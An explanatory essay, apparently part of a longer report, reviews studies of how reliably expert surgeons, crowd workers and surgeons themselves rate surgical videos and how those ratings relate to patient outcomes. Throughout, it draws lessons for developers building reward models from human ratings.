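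Agreement also varies with the task. *The Utility of Peers and Trained Raters* (2022) estimated that two raters would be enough to assess one surgical task reliably, while another would take more than 11 faculty surgeons. Even within one operation, agreement varies with what raters are asked to judge. Reviewers in *Video Based Assessment of Operative Competency in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2025) agreed almost perfectly on how long the surgeon took to reach a key view of the anatomy (an ICC of 0.96) and very well on perforations of the gallbladder during dissection (0.89). They agreed much less about redundant movements when inserting instruments (0.47).

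Those results complicate the use of a tacit standard as a measurement. The surgeons' numbers were least consistent for redundant movement, the item that most needs a surgeon's judgment. A stopwatch could measure the time, and many people could learn to spot a perforation. Surgeons have also agreed poorly when scoring kidney operations and ureteroscopies, and physicians disagree about the quality of AI answers.

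### How many raters it takes

Averaging the scores of several inconsistent raters can produce a fairly reliable score. Suppose that real differences between performances make up 40% of the variance in one rater's scores and error makes up the other 60%, so that a single rater's reliability is 0.40. If three raters' errors are independent, averaging their scores cuts the error variance from 60 to 20 and leaves the other 40 unchanged. Reliability rises to 40 / (40 + 20), or 0.67.

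The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability:

*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* at 0.40, the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of 0.87, and it takes fourteen raters to reach the high-stakes threshold of 0.90. An *r* of 0.40 is realistic, since it is the middle of the range that Gates and colleagues found. The Michigan kidney project had at least three surgeons review each clip. Three would give a reliability of 0.67 if they agreed about as well as the surgeons in Gates's study.

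The formula also works backwards, giving the reliability of a single rater from that of an average. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* reports on 283 gallbladder removals, each scored by a surgeon and a resident for how clearly the operator had exposed the anatomy. The overall ICC for the average of the two scores was 0.63, so one rater alone would have a reliability of about 0.46.

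Adding raters cannot make up for a small sample of performances. In *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*, 20 surgeons rated a computer system that identifies blood vessels during bowel surgery. For perceived accuracy, the single-rater ICC was 0.806 and the ICC for the average of all 20 was 0.988, as the formula predicts. Both figures are high, but the surgeons rated only ten videos, so the confidence interval for the single-rater ICC ran from 0.49 to 1.00.

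A developer may be able to avoid the expense of fourteen raters per performance. A certifying board has to get one candidate's score right, but a reward model learns from thousands of examples, and independent errors in single ratings partly cancel across similar examples. When low reliability comes from such errors, it mainly means that the developer has to collect more ratings.

The ICC counts errors that raters share as real differences between performances. Suppose that raters add a point for a steady camera without noticing it, as in the first section's example, and that 10 of the 40 units of "real" variance come from the camera and 30 from skill. All 40 still count as real differences, because every rater responds to them.

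| Raters averaged | Reported reliability | Share of variance due to skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Adding raters helps by reducing the noise that obscures skill. But the skill share can never exceed 0.75, however close the reported reliability gets to 1. The camera's share also grows, from 0.10 with one rater to 0.23 with fourteen. A system learning from the larger panel's scores would therefore get a clearer signal both to operate well and to hold the camera still.

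### Easy cases and hard ones

A single reliability figure for a set of videos can hide much of the variation between them. In *Development and preliminary validation of a new task-based objective procedure-specific assessment* (2024), Nikolian, Camacho and colleagues asked six expert surgeons to watch 20 videos of keyhole hernia repair and mark eight parts of the operation as safe or unsafe. Agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.97 across the eight items and was generally higher for easier cases. In the 2025 gallbladder study, agreement also declined as tasks became more complex.

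Gallagher, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater Reliability for Metrics Scored in a Binary Fashion*, found that raters agreed less about residents who made more errors. Ten experienced shoulder surgeons, working in five fixed pairs, scored recordings of 44 residents repairing the torn rim of a shoulder socket. They marked each of 45 steps and 77 possible errors yes or no. The two surgeons in each pair gave the same answer on 93% of the items on average, and never on fewer than 84%. The correlation between the number of errors a resident made and the raters' agreement was −0.86.

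Part of that decline may be arithmetic. When a resident makes few errors, the raters mostly agree that nothing happened, and each additional error gives them something to disagree about. If a resident completed 40 of the 45 steps and made 6 of the 77 errors, two raters who ticked that many boxes in each list at random would still agree on about 84% of the items, above the 80% that Gallagher and colleagues required. On those assumptions, 93% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.57.

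Whatever causes the decline, if most of the videos in a reliability study are straightforward, the overall figure will overstate how well experts agree on the difficult ones. A developer who measures agreement on routine outputs and then trains a system on hard ones would likewise overestimate agreement on the hard ones.

### Three explanations of disagreement

The right response to disagreement between raters depends on its cause. Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the 'black box' differently*, reviewed research on how assessors judge trainee doctors at work and found three explanations for disagreement. Assessors may apply the criteria incorrectly because they are undertrained. They may make errors that training does not fix. Or they may be noticing different but real aspects of the trainee's performance.

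These explanations can all be true at once, but blaming poor training or human fallibility means assuming that a performance has one true score and that departures from it are errors. That assumption isn't needed if assessors see different real things. The review mostly covers doctors dealing with patients, where assessors judge qualities such as professionalism as well as technique, so its conclusions may apply less well to surgical video.

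### Undertrained raters

Gingerich and colleagues cite evidence that assessors interpret words like "satisfactory" very differently. Many compare a trainee with themselves, which is a problem if their own skills are weak. Some raise marks to be popular. Assessors also make inferences that go beyond what they saw, without realising it.

In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar describes a randomised trial with 47 surgeons in which training had no significant effect on the reliability or validity of the assessment tools. The training group watched a seven-minute video that explained the forms and what kind of performance deserved each score. All the surgeons then scored ten recordings of trainees stitching and tying knots.

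| Form | Reliability with training | Reliability without |
|---|---|---|
| Global rating scale | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Mark on a 10 cm line | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Checklist | 0.46 | 0.33 |

All three differences favoured training, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Adequate power would have required each surgeon to score about 60 recordings. Even with training, no form reached 0.80.

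The video was also worded as vaguely as the forms, since it defined "unnecessary force" partly as grasping the skin edges too roughly.

In *Training less-experienced faculty improves reliability of skills assessment in cardiac surgery*, Lou, Lee and colleagues (2014) had nine surgeons spend 30 minutes discussing short clips that illustrated scores of 1, 3 and 5 on each of ten items for joining blood vessels. After the discussion, agreement on overall scores rose from an ICC of 0.76 to 0.90, and agreement on pass/fail decisions rose from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78. Before it, the surgeons had barely agreed on "bite", which concerns how the needle takes up tissue (ICC 0.09).

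Example clips are an attractive way to teach a standard that experts cannot fully put into words, but this study had no control group. The surgeons also scored only two performances before the training and two different ones afterwards, and the second pair may have been easier to tell apart. Lou and colleagues also cite a half-day workshop for physicians that produced no significant improvement, with ICCs of 0.40 to 0.43 before and 0.43 to 0.53 after.

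Raters tend to receive much more training in studies with very high agreement. Gallagher's surgeons attended an eight-hour meeting, scored four practice videos and discussed their differences in conference calls. Three of the ten had helped to write the definitions. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* describes a similar programme, in which two bowel surgeons could begin scoring the study videos only once they consistently agreed on at least 80% of items.

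If disagreement comes from poor training, a developer should train the raters before averaging their scores, and would then need fewer raters. Averaging untrained raters' scores is risky because the raters may share a misunderstanding. But training can also create a shared bias. Surgeons who have spent eight hours learning one set of conventions will probably agree even where the conventions are wrong, and admitting raters only once they agree cannot reveal that error.

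### Fallible raters

Gingerich and colleagues note that decades of research have found comparatively little effect from clearer frameworks and better training. One explanation is that working memory is too small to record a whole performance, so assessors have to fit what they see into categories they already hold. They may later fill gaps in their memory with what they expected to see. Stereotypes can alter what they notice, how they judge it and what they recall. Their judgements also shift with context, often without their knowing it.

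A longer checklist could make this worse by giving the assessor more to keep in mind. *The mental workload of conducting research in assessor cognition* (Gingerich and Yeates, 2019) discusses a review of attempts to reduce that load. The attempts improved markers of assessment quality, but researchers could not show that reduced mental load was the reason for the improvement.

Averaging raters' scores works best against random errors. One rater may be tired, another may have looked away at the wrong moment, and a third may mark a performance down because the one before it was brilliant. These errors tend to cancel if the raters work separately and watch the videos in different orders. If they all watch the same brilliant performance first, the whole panel marks the next surgeon too low.

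Adding raters does not cancel out stereotypes that most of the panel holds. Showing only gloved hands, as the recordings in the rater-training trial did, is a better remedy because it removes some of the triggering cues before the raters judge the performance.

### Raters who see different real things

Experienced clinicians often diagnose by recognising patterns rather than working through a list of symptoms. Gingerich and colleagues cite research suggesting that experienced assessors judge trainees in much the same way. Even under time pressure, these assessors seem able to pick out cues associated with a trainee's later performance. Because each assessor has learned from different cases, two assessors may notice different cues in the same performance, and both may be right.

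A surgeon who mostly operates on cancer might give a bowel dissection a 4 because it removed a generous margin of tissue. A colleague who often repairs injured ureters might give it a 2 because the instruments passed too close to a ureter. The average is 3, the same as for a dissection that both raters thought was mediocre, but the surgeons who performed the two dissections need different advice.

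The loss is greater when a learner maximises the average. Suppose one style of operating gets a 5 from the cancer surgeon and a 2 from the colleague, while another gets a 3 from both. The first style averages 3.5, so training would favour it, and the learner would keep passing close to the ureter. If the colleague's low mark reflects a real danger, a developer should score that danger separately or treat it as a limit the learner may not cross.

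The evidence for this explanation is more indirect than for the other two. Experts plausibly notice different things, and some evidence supports this, but it does not show that any particular disagreement is legitimate. For example, a surgeon may have a fixed dislike of a good technique.

Researchers can separate stable differences between raters from random ones by asking them to score the same clips again some weeks later. If a surgeon gives a clip a 2 the first time and a 4 a month later, the difference is probably noise, and averaging will reduce it. If she gives it a 2 both times while her colleague gives it a 4 both times, they are applying different standards. Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate, in *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability*, use a statistical model that separates the effect of a rater's role from random differences between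 individual raters. A surgical study could use the same approach to isolate the effect of a rater's specialty.

A stable difference between raters could be either insight or prejudice, and the ratings alone cannot show which. *Seeing the 'black box' differently* recommends drawing on all three explanations rather than choosing one. For a developer, that would mean training raters on examples, averaging out their random errors, and keeping individual scores and comments so that someone can investigate when the same raters repeatedly disagree about the same kind of work.

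## Crowds, novices and surgeons themselves as judges

Averaging several surgeons' marks makes a score more reliable, but surgeons are slow and expensive raters. Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein*, cite an estimate of $75 to $126 for three surgeons to review one ten-minute video. A crowd rater, someone without surgical training who scores videos online, gets roughly 50 cents to a dollar. A study needs 30 or more crowd raters per video, so crowds save less money than the pay per rater suggests, but they save a great deal of time.

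Claim 4 is that a cheaper judge can preserve the experts' standard. Surgical researchers have tested crowd raters more than any other substitute for experts. The surgeon who did the operation is the cheapest judge.

### How a crowd scores an operation

Chen, White and colleagues describe an early version of the method in *Crowd-Sourcing Assessment of Technical Skills (C-SATS)*. Prospective raters first answer a screening question that tests whether they can tell a high-performing surgeon from a low-performing one. Raters then watch a video and score use of both hands, depth perception and efficiency from 1 to 5 each, for a total between 3 and 15. The organisers average the raters' totals.

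Ten expert surgeons gave the test video a mean score of 12.11, compared with 12.21 from 501 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 12.06 from 110 Facebook users. The surgeons took 28 days to reply, while the Mechanical Turk workers took five. But because there was only one video, a crowd that gave every surgeon a 12 would have matched the experts about as well.

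Later studies added safeguards. Powers and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks with a 95% approval rating, and they used "attention check" questions to catch workers clicking at random. Most studies collect 30 to 50 ratings per clip. The figure of 30 comes from an estimate that the average of 30 ratings would have a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points between individual raters, so one crowd rater's score is very imprecise. A larger crowd would narrow the interval but, like a larger panel of surgeons, would not correct a mistake that its members share.

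### Where crowds matched surgeons

Crowd scores have correlated well with expert scores on short practice tasks. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, White, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015) filmed 49 surgeons doing two robotic exercises and had 30 crowd raters and three experts score each video on a modified GEARS form. Cronbach's alpha between the crowd's and the experts' average scores was 0.84 for one task and 0.92 for the other. If both sets of scores were equally spread out, those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.72 and 0.85. Alpha measures association, so these figures don't show that the crowd gave the same scores as the experts.

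Polin, Siddiqui and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing*, found correlations of 0.75 to 0.91 between crowd and expert scores across five kinds of robotic surgery drill. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, by Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), twelve surgeons closed the bladders of live pigs, and 50 crowd raters and seven experts scored each video. The two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.95. The crowd finished in under five hours, while the experts took 14 days. Conditions favoured a high correlation, since the surgeons varied in experience and the experts agreed well among themselves (0.89).

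At the University of California, Irvine, 25 applicants for urology training performed four tasks on their interview day. *C-SATS* reports that the organisers collected 3,938 crowd ratings in less than three and a half hours, whereas 150 expert ratings took an average of 22 days to arrive. Agreement depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Crowd compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving pegs with keyhole instruments | Faculty experts | 0.92 |
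| Robotic suturing | Faculty experts | 0.86 |
| Tying knots by hand | Faculty experts | 0.62 |
| Simulator exercise | Simulator's own measurements | 0.32 |

No applicant was in the top five of one group's ranking and the bottom five of the other's, so the crowd's ratings were good enough for a rough sort of the applicants. *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016), a study of robotic prostate removal in Michigan, likewise found that crowd and surgeon raters agreed on the order of the lowest-scoring surgeons.

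Thomas Lendvay, a urologist in Seattle, co-wrote most of these studies. C-SATS is now a company that sells such scoring, and Powers and colleagues thank its staff and Lendvay for organising their ratings. These ties make replications by other groups more valuable, but they are no reason to dismiss the results.

### How a crowd can match experts who disagree

In a study by Powers and colleagues, five surgeons, from residents to senior staff, supplied 14 clips in which they exposed the artery and vein of a kidney. At least three experts and 30 crowd raters scored each clip. The crowd's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.82, which seems incompatible with the ICC of only 0.38 among the experts themselves. The experts had already completed a training module and a test, which excluded two of the original five for scoring more than three points away from a reference score.

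Both figures can be true because the ICC compares individual experts, while the correlation compares averages. If 0.38 is the reliability of one expert, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.65 for the average of three. A perfect measure of what the experts had in common should then correlate with their average at only √0.65, or about 0.81. On that assumption, the crowd's ratings captured nearly everything the experts agreed on.

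That is probably too generous. With 14 clips, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.94, and the uncertainty is greater still because several clips came from the same surgeon. The ICC may also have included differences in how harshly the experts scored, which would lower it without affecting the correlation.

Suppose one of three experts marks a surgeon down for pulling on the vein, another notices that he has strayed from the best layer of tissue, and all three notice that he is hesitant. Averaging their scores dilutes the first two observations and keeps the third, which a layperson can see too. A crowd can therefore match the panel's average while missing the faults that a surgeon is on the panel to catch.

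The scores for force sensitivity fit this account. Crowd and expert scores correlated at only 0.35 on force sensitivity, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on the other GEARS domains. A viewer has to judge force from how the tissue moves, which probably takes some knowledge of how much force kidney vessels can withstand. Powers and colleagues treat the low correlation as an anomaly that needs replication.

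### Where crowds failed

Crowd scoring failed most completely in ureteroscopy, in which a surgeon passes a thin flexible camera up to the kidney, in this case to break up stones with a laser. In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed*, Conti, Brubaker and colleagues (2018) had 487 crowd workers and five experts review 30 videos of residents. The crowd's scores correlated with the experts' on only one domain, stone retrieval (0.60). The crowd also tended to give lower scores to more senior residents (a correlation of −0.44).

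The crowd isn't to blame for most of this, because the experts' ICC for the overall score was below 0.001, which left no expert standard to match. The camera sits at the tip of the instrument and doesn't show the surgeon's hands, so the videos may show too little to judge. Senior residents may also have been handling the harder stones. Claim 2, that experts agree, failed here, so claim 4 could not be tested.

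Cataract surgery is a better test because the experts were highly consistent. In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery*, Paley, Grove and colleagues (2021) had five experts and more than 300 crowd workers grade 50 videos from surgeons at every stage from first-year resident to senior doctor. The crowd's scores correlated strongly with the experts' (0.865), but the crowd scored residents in all three years of training higher than the experts did, and it overestimated novices most. The crowd could rank these surgeons fairly well, but applying an expert pass mark to its scores would have passed residents whom the experts would have failed.

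Students who had edited the cataract videos gave scores closer to the experts' than the crowd did. They may have learned from seeing so many operations, but they also differed from the crowd workers in other ways.

Crowds have done worse on long, complicated operations. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) cut videos of eight keyhole oesophagus removals into 64 clips. Two experts and about 30 crowd raters scored each clip on four GOALS domains. The experts also scored the full recordings, which averaged three and a half hours, on a form written for this operation.

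The experts' total GOALS scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the specialised form, while the crowd's total GOALS scores correlated at 0.19 with those same expert scores. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only eight operations, and the experts had an advantage because their opinion of an operation could carry over from one form to the other. But the crowd also agreed poorly with the experts when both used the same form, with an ICC of 0.18 for the clip scores.

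The experts and the crowd gave the clips the same mean score, 14.34 out of 20, but the experts' scores ranged from 7.50 to 19.50 and the crowd's only from 12.84 to 15.63. Part of this difference arises because averages of 30 people's scores vary less than averages of two people's. Even so, the crowd rated many clips as average that the experts thought very good or very poor, and comparing only the means would hide this disagreement.

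For *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (2023), Olsen, Konge and colleagues recruited 149 Danish volunteers with a median age of 65, close in age to people who might need a prostate operation. The volunteers made 1,490 ratings of 45 videos of 15 surgeons operating on a simulator. Five of the surgeons were novices at robotic surgery, five were experienced robotic surgeons who had never done this operation, and five did it regularly.

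Ratings by two trained surgeons separated the novices from the regular operators, but the volunteers' ratings did so on only one of the three parts of the operation. After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of both the intermediates' and the regular operators' videos.

The 25 volunteers with healthcare training, mostly care workers and nurses, gave scores slightly further from the surgeons' than the other volunteers did. Olsen and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that medical students cannot assess surgeons doing this operation. The volunteers had the form explained to them but did not practise rating, while the two surgeons had discussed trial videos until they agreed, so differences between the two groups' scores may reflect training in rating as well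 as surgical expertise.

A crowd may also fail to connect technique with overall competence. Deal, Scully and colleagues (2020), in *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance*, compared technique scores for 32 residents' operations with ratings of overall performance and of the guidance the resident needed. The correlations ran from 0.59 to 0.93 for supervising surgeons, while the confidence intervals for all four of the crowd's correlations included zero. The supervisors had just operated with the resident and filled in every form at one sitting, so a single impression could have raised all their scores.

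These failures are a minority of the published results. *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a systematic review by several of the same Danish researchers, found 32 studies. Crowd ratings generally correlated with expert ratings at between 0.7 and 0.95, though six studies found a questionable link or no significant one. The review concluded that crowds can give accurate feedback even on live surgery. Its search ended in April 2021, before the oesophagus and simulated prostate studies appeared.

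Crowds generally judge simple tasks better than complicated operations, but there are exceptions in both directions, such as the kidney vessels and the hand-tied knots.

### Speed as a cue

Crowd raters may be judging what anyone can see, such as whether the instruments move quickly and smoothly. Such movement is most of the skill in a peg-transfer exercise, so laypeople and surgeons agree there, but it is a smaller part of the skill in a cancer operation.

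For *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception*, Kelly, Petersen and colleagues (2019) took ten peg-transfer videos, five by obvious experts and five by obvious novices, and played them at speeds from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal. Forty crowd raters scored each version. Every version of a video contained the same movements, so any change in the scores had to come from the playback speed.

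Each 0.4× increase in playback speed raised scores by an average of 0.72 points for experts' videos and 0.24 for novices', on a scale from 4 to 20. At that rate, doubling the speed of an expert's video adds about 1.8 points. Scores for depth perception, use of both hands and tissue handling rose almost as much as scores for efficiency. In a separate test, crowd raters could tell when a video's speed had been altered, so the effect isn't simply due to raters failing to notice the change.

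Kelly and colleagues suggest that faster playback makes experts' movements look smoother and their few mistakes harder to see, while novices' larger mistakes remain visible. That is plausible, but they didn't vary smoothness separately from speed, so the effect of smoothness alone on crowd scores is unknown.

The effect also appears in real surgery, but is much smaller. Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, repeated the test on the first minute of 56 robotic operations. On a scale from 5 to 25, doubling the speed would add about 0.2 points for the higher-rated surgeons and 0.3 for the lower-rated ones. These gains are small, but most of the operations in the collection had scored in a narrow range, between 20 and 22. At the fastest speed, the two groups looked almost equally skilled.

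The same study raises doubts about short clips. An earlier crowd had scored about 15 minutes of each operation, and the researchers used those scores to label half the surgeons "expert" and half "proficient". When new raters saw only the first minute at normal speed, 22 of the 56 surgeons changed category. Sorting them at random would have changed the category of about 28. Skill may vary from minute to minute, as the researchers suggest, or the scores may be too close together to sort surgeons reliably.

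Neither playback study included expert raters, so surgeons may be just as easily swayed. Experts' scores do rise with speed in some operations. In the cataract study, the correlation between an operation's length and its expert score was −0.927. Length alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in the experts' scores, while the ratings from a crowd of 300 people accounted for about 75%.

That result also counts against the idea that crowds score almost entirely on speed. When Paley and colleagues combined the crowd's score with the length of the video, they explained 92% of the variation in expert scores, and 80% in a separate set of videos. If the crowd's scores had already fully reflected speed, adding the length should have helped much less.

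Evidence on real operating times is mixed too. *Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025) cites *Correlation between operative time and crowd-sourced skills assessment for robotic bariatric surgery* (Addison, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that operating time does not correlate with skill scores. One author of the 2021 paper works full-time for C-SATS. In Laverty and colleagues' own data, shorter operations went with higher scores among surgeons who had done the procedure at least 50 times, but not clearly among all participants. Total time depends on the patient as well as the surgeon's pace, so it is a weaker test of how speed affects ratings than changing the playback speed. Speed evidently influences crowd raters, but they must respond to other things as well.

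### Good technique and the wrong decision

Crowd scores matter most when the surgeon who looks more fluent does not have the better judgement. For example, two surgeons might each remove a gallbladder. One moves quickly and neatly, and cuts a duct that she has only partly exposed. The other stops, clears away more fat, looks from both sides and cuts four minutes later. A rater who judges by movement will prefer the first surgeon, even though a patient should prefer the second.

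*Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety* (Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2017) came closest to testing this. The critical view of safety is a clear exposure of the anatomy that surgeons should obtain before they cut, to avoid cutting the wrong duct. The researchers prepared 160 public videos of gallbladder surgery, each lasting up to a minute and ending when the surgeon clipped or cut something. Crowd raters watched a tutorial and then scored both general technique and the critical view. Five experts did the same for 40 of the videos, ten from each quarter of the technique scores.

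The crowd's scores for the critical view correlated with the experts' at 0.89. The crowd was probably not just repeating its impression of technique, because the experts' technique and critical-view scores correlated at only 0.71. Laypeople had learned to apply a standard someone had put into words. The evenly spread sample probably made the correlation between crowd and experts higher than it would be among surgeons of similar ability.

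The general technique scores were much less reassuring. The crowd and the experts both rated 16 videos as showing top technique, but only two of those (12.5%) had a satisfactory critical view. Technique and safety were correlated across the whole set, but even the surgeons who looked most skilful usually cut without the view they needed. The fault lies with the form rather than the crowd, since the experts' technique scores didn't reveal the problem either, and a specific question about the anatomy was needed to find it.

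Developers may therefore be able to rely on laypeople to check a narrow criterion that an expert has explained, even if they judge overall quality poorly.

It is less clear whether crowd raters can tell that a surgeon is in the right plane, the layer where tissues separate safely. The oesophagus study comes closest to testing this, because its specialised form includes exposure and execution at each phase, and the crowd's general scores were only weakly related to scores on that form. But Ketel and colleagues thought the form too technical for laypeople and did not ask them to use it, so the study doesn't show what a crowd could learn from a good tutorial on planes.

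Nobody seems to have tested whether crowds recognise when a surgeon ought to slow down. The playback experiments don't test this, because they speed up the whole clip evenly, so a surgeon who slows near an artery still slows relative to the rest of the clip. A better test would use pairs of clips of the same surgeon, one slowing before a dangerous structure and the other slowing for no reason. Raters who respond only to pace would mark both down.

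### Why separating novices from experts proves little

Many of these studies check their scores by testing whether experienced surgeons get higher ones. *Validation of educational assessments* calls it a mistake to justify an assessment by such comparisons, which appear in 73% of studies of simulation-based assessment. Its example is a test meant to measure suturing that instead measures sterile technique. Senior doctors would outscore medical students because they are better at both, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the test measured suturing.

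Experts and novices differ in many ways besides skill. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* mentions the "grey hair index", a joke in this literature about a measure that separates the two groups perfectly but has nothing to do with skill. Speed has the same weakness as a measure of judgement, since experienced surgeons tend to be both quicker and wiser. A reward model could likewise separate consultants' answers from students' simply because the consultants' are shorter.

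Failing such a comparison is more informative than passing it, if the groups differ in skill. Olsen and colleagues argue that earlier crowd studies made the test too easy by using novices who were nothing like the trainees a hospital would assess. A crowd that can pick out a medical student holding the instruments for the first time may be no help in deciding which of two senior residents is ready to operate alone.

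Laverty and colleagues used the commercial C-SATS service for a harder comparison, between trainees and practising surgeons. Forty-eight surgeons submitted 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs. For gallbladder removals, residents and fellows averaged 20.21 out of 25 and practising surgeons 20.25. For hernia repairs, the averages were 20.45 and 20.46. Scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had done, but not among surgeons with fewer than 50, for whom a test of readiness would be most useful.

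But the groups may not have differed much in skill. The trainees were all senior, and their median time for a gallbladder operation was 36 minutes, against 32 for the practising surgeons. The GEARS form also has no item for the critical view of safety, so nobody could earn points for achieving it. *Does Surgeon Experience Correlate with Crowd-Sourced Skill Assessment in Robotic Bariatric Surgery?* (2022) reports the opposite result. More experienced surgeons scored higher across 154 stomach operations, though the study included only 14 surgeons.

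Patient outcomes are a better check on crowd ratings than surgeons' seniority. UroToday's *AUA 2017* (2017) describes a Michigan study in which 285 crowd raters scored clips of 29 surgeons joining the bladder to the urethra after removing the prostate. The researchers used a registry of 2,256 patients to compare the lowest-rated and highest-rated quarters of surgeons, with seven or eight surgeons in each. Patients of the highest-rated surgeons were less likely to need their catheter replaced or to return to hospital, but no less likely to bleed heavily. So crowd scores can reflect differences that matter to patients, at least for a short stitching task.

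Crowd scores can also miss an improvement. *Association of Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills and Outcomes* (2024) follows five urologists who received C-SATS scores and feedback from colleagues for a year. Their patients had fewer cases of sepsis and fewer pelvic fluid collections than in the year before, but the surgeons' scores did not change significantly. The reductions only just reached statistical significance, and there was no comparison group, so the programme may not have caused them.

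### Surgeons scoring themselves

The surgeon who performed an operation knows what she intended and felt, which no one watching the video can know, but she also has the strongest reason to think it went well.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (2020), Varban, Thumma and colleagues asked 25 surgeons to submit a video of a typical sleeve gastrectomy, an operation that removes part of the stomach to treat obesity. The surgeons scored themselves, and their peers scored them, from 1 ("surgeon-in-training") to 5 ("master surgeon"). Self-ratings ranged from 2.5 to 5.

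The researchers divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peer rating. The six surgeons who overrated themselves most had an average ratio of 1.58, and the six with the lowest ratios averaged 0.94. Peers gave the first group an average rating of 2.98 and the second 3.79. Multiplying each group's average ratio by its average peer rating suggests that the first group rated themselves about 4.7 and the second about 3.6, so self-ratings would have put the two groups in the wrong order.

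Complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy were similar for the overraters and the other surgeons. After gastric bypass, a more complex operation that the videos did not show, leaks occurred in 0.65% of the overraters' patients and 0.27% of the others'. The two groups of surgeons had similar experience.

Varban and colleagues conclude that video can identify surgeons with poor self-awareness who might benefit from coaching. But a low peer score raises the ratio, so the method tends to put less skilled surgeons among the overraters. The extra leaks may come from weaker technique rather than misplaced confidence. Researchers could separate the two by comparing surgeons with equal peer scores but different self-ratings, but 25 surgeons are too few for that.

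## Whether higher ratings go with better patient outcomes

In the self-rating study, the surgeons who overrated their own skill had received low ratings from their peers. Their patients had more leaks after gastric bypass but no more complications after sleeve gastrectomy. The evidence for claim 3, that experts' ratings track what is really wanted, is similarly mixed.

Few studies have compared surgeons' ratings with records of what happened to their patients. Of the 55 studies of video tools that Grüter and colleagues reviewed, 12 made this comparison, eight in obesity surgery and four in bowel surgery.

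### Twenty surgeons in Michigan

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known comparison of skill ratings with patient outcomes. Twenty surgeons each chose one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was, and the twenty surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared risk-adjusted complication rates between the lowest-rated and highest-rated quarters of surgeons, using outcomes for 10,343 patients from an externally audited registry.

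| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The raters saw only one operation per surgeon, so neither the surgeon's reputation nor the patients' recovery could have swayed them. Surgeons chose their own videos, which probably made the weaker surgeons look better, but complication rates still differed almost threefold between the higher-rated and lower-rated groups.

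But each of those groups contained only five surgeons. Any other difference between the two groups, such as better nursing in their hospitals, would look like an effect of skill. The death rates also depend on very few deaths. If each quarter of the surgeons had treated the same number of patients, the rates would amount to about seven deaths in one group and one in the other.

Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues objected in a letter about the paper, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, so the finding might not hold for operations with more varied approaches. Birkmeyer and colleagues called their own findings preliminary. The university went further in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2013), where it suggested that similar methods could be invaluable for recertifying surgeons.

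### Colon surgery and a built-in check

A 2020 study in Illinois extended the test to colon surgery. It is one of seven studies in the review *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023). Seventeen surgeons from 11 hospitals each submitted a video of themselves removing the right side of a colon by keyhole surgery. At least ten peers and two experts rated each video.

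Higher-rated surgeons had fewer complications after colon operations, with a correlation of −0.54. The adjusted complication rate was 20.6% for the four lowest-rated surgeons and 15.5% for the five highest-rated.

The ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation in complication rates between surgeons. This figure is much less informative about whether a particular patient will have a complication. It is also very imprecise because it comes from only 17 surgeons. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.08 to −0.81, so the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about two-thirds.

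The four lowest-rated surgeons performed only 26 of the 1,120 colon operations in the data, so a complication rate of about 20% is roughly five patients. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that drew on 43,841 procedures across the whole network and pulled unreliable estimates towards the average. This method is reasonable, but it makes the 20.6% complication rate depend a lot on the model.

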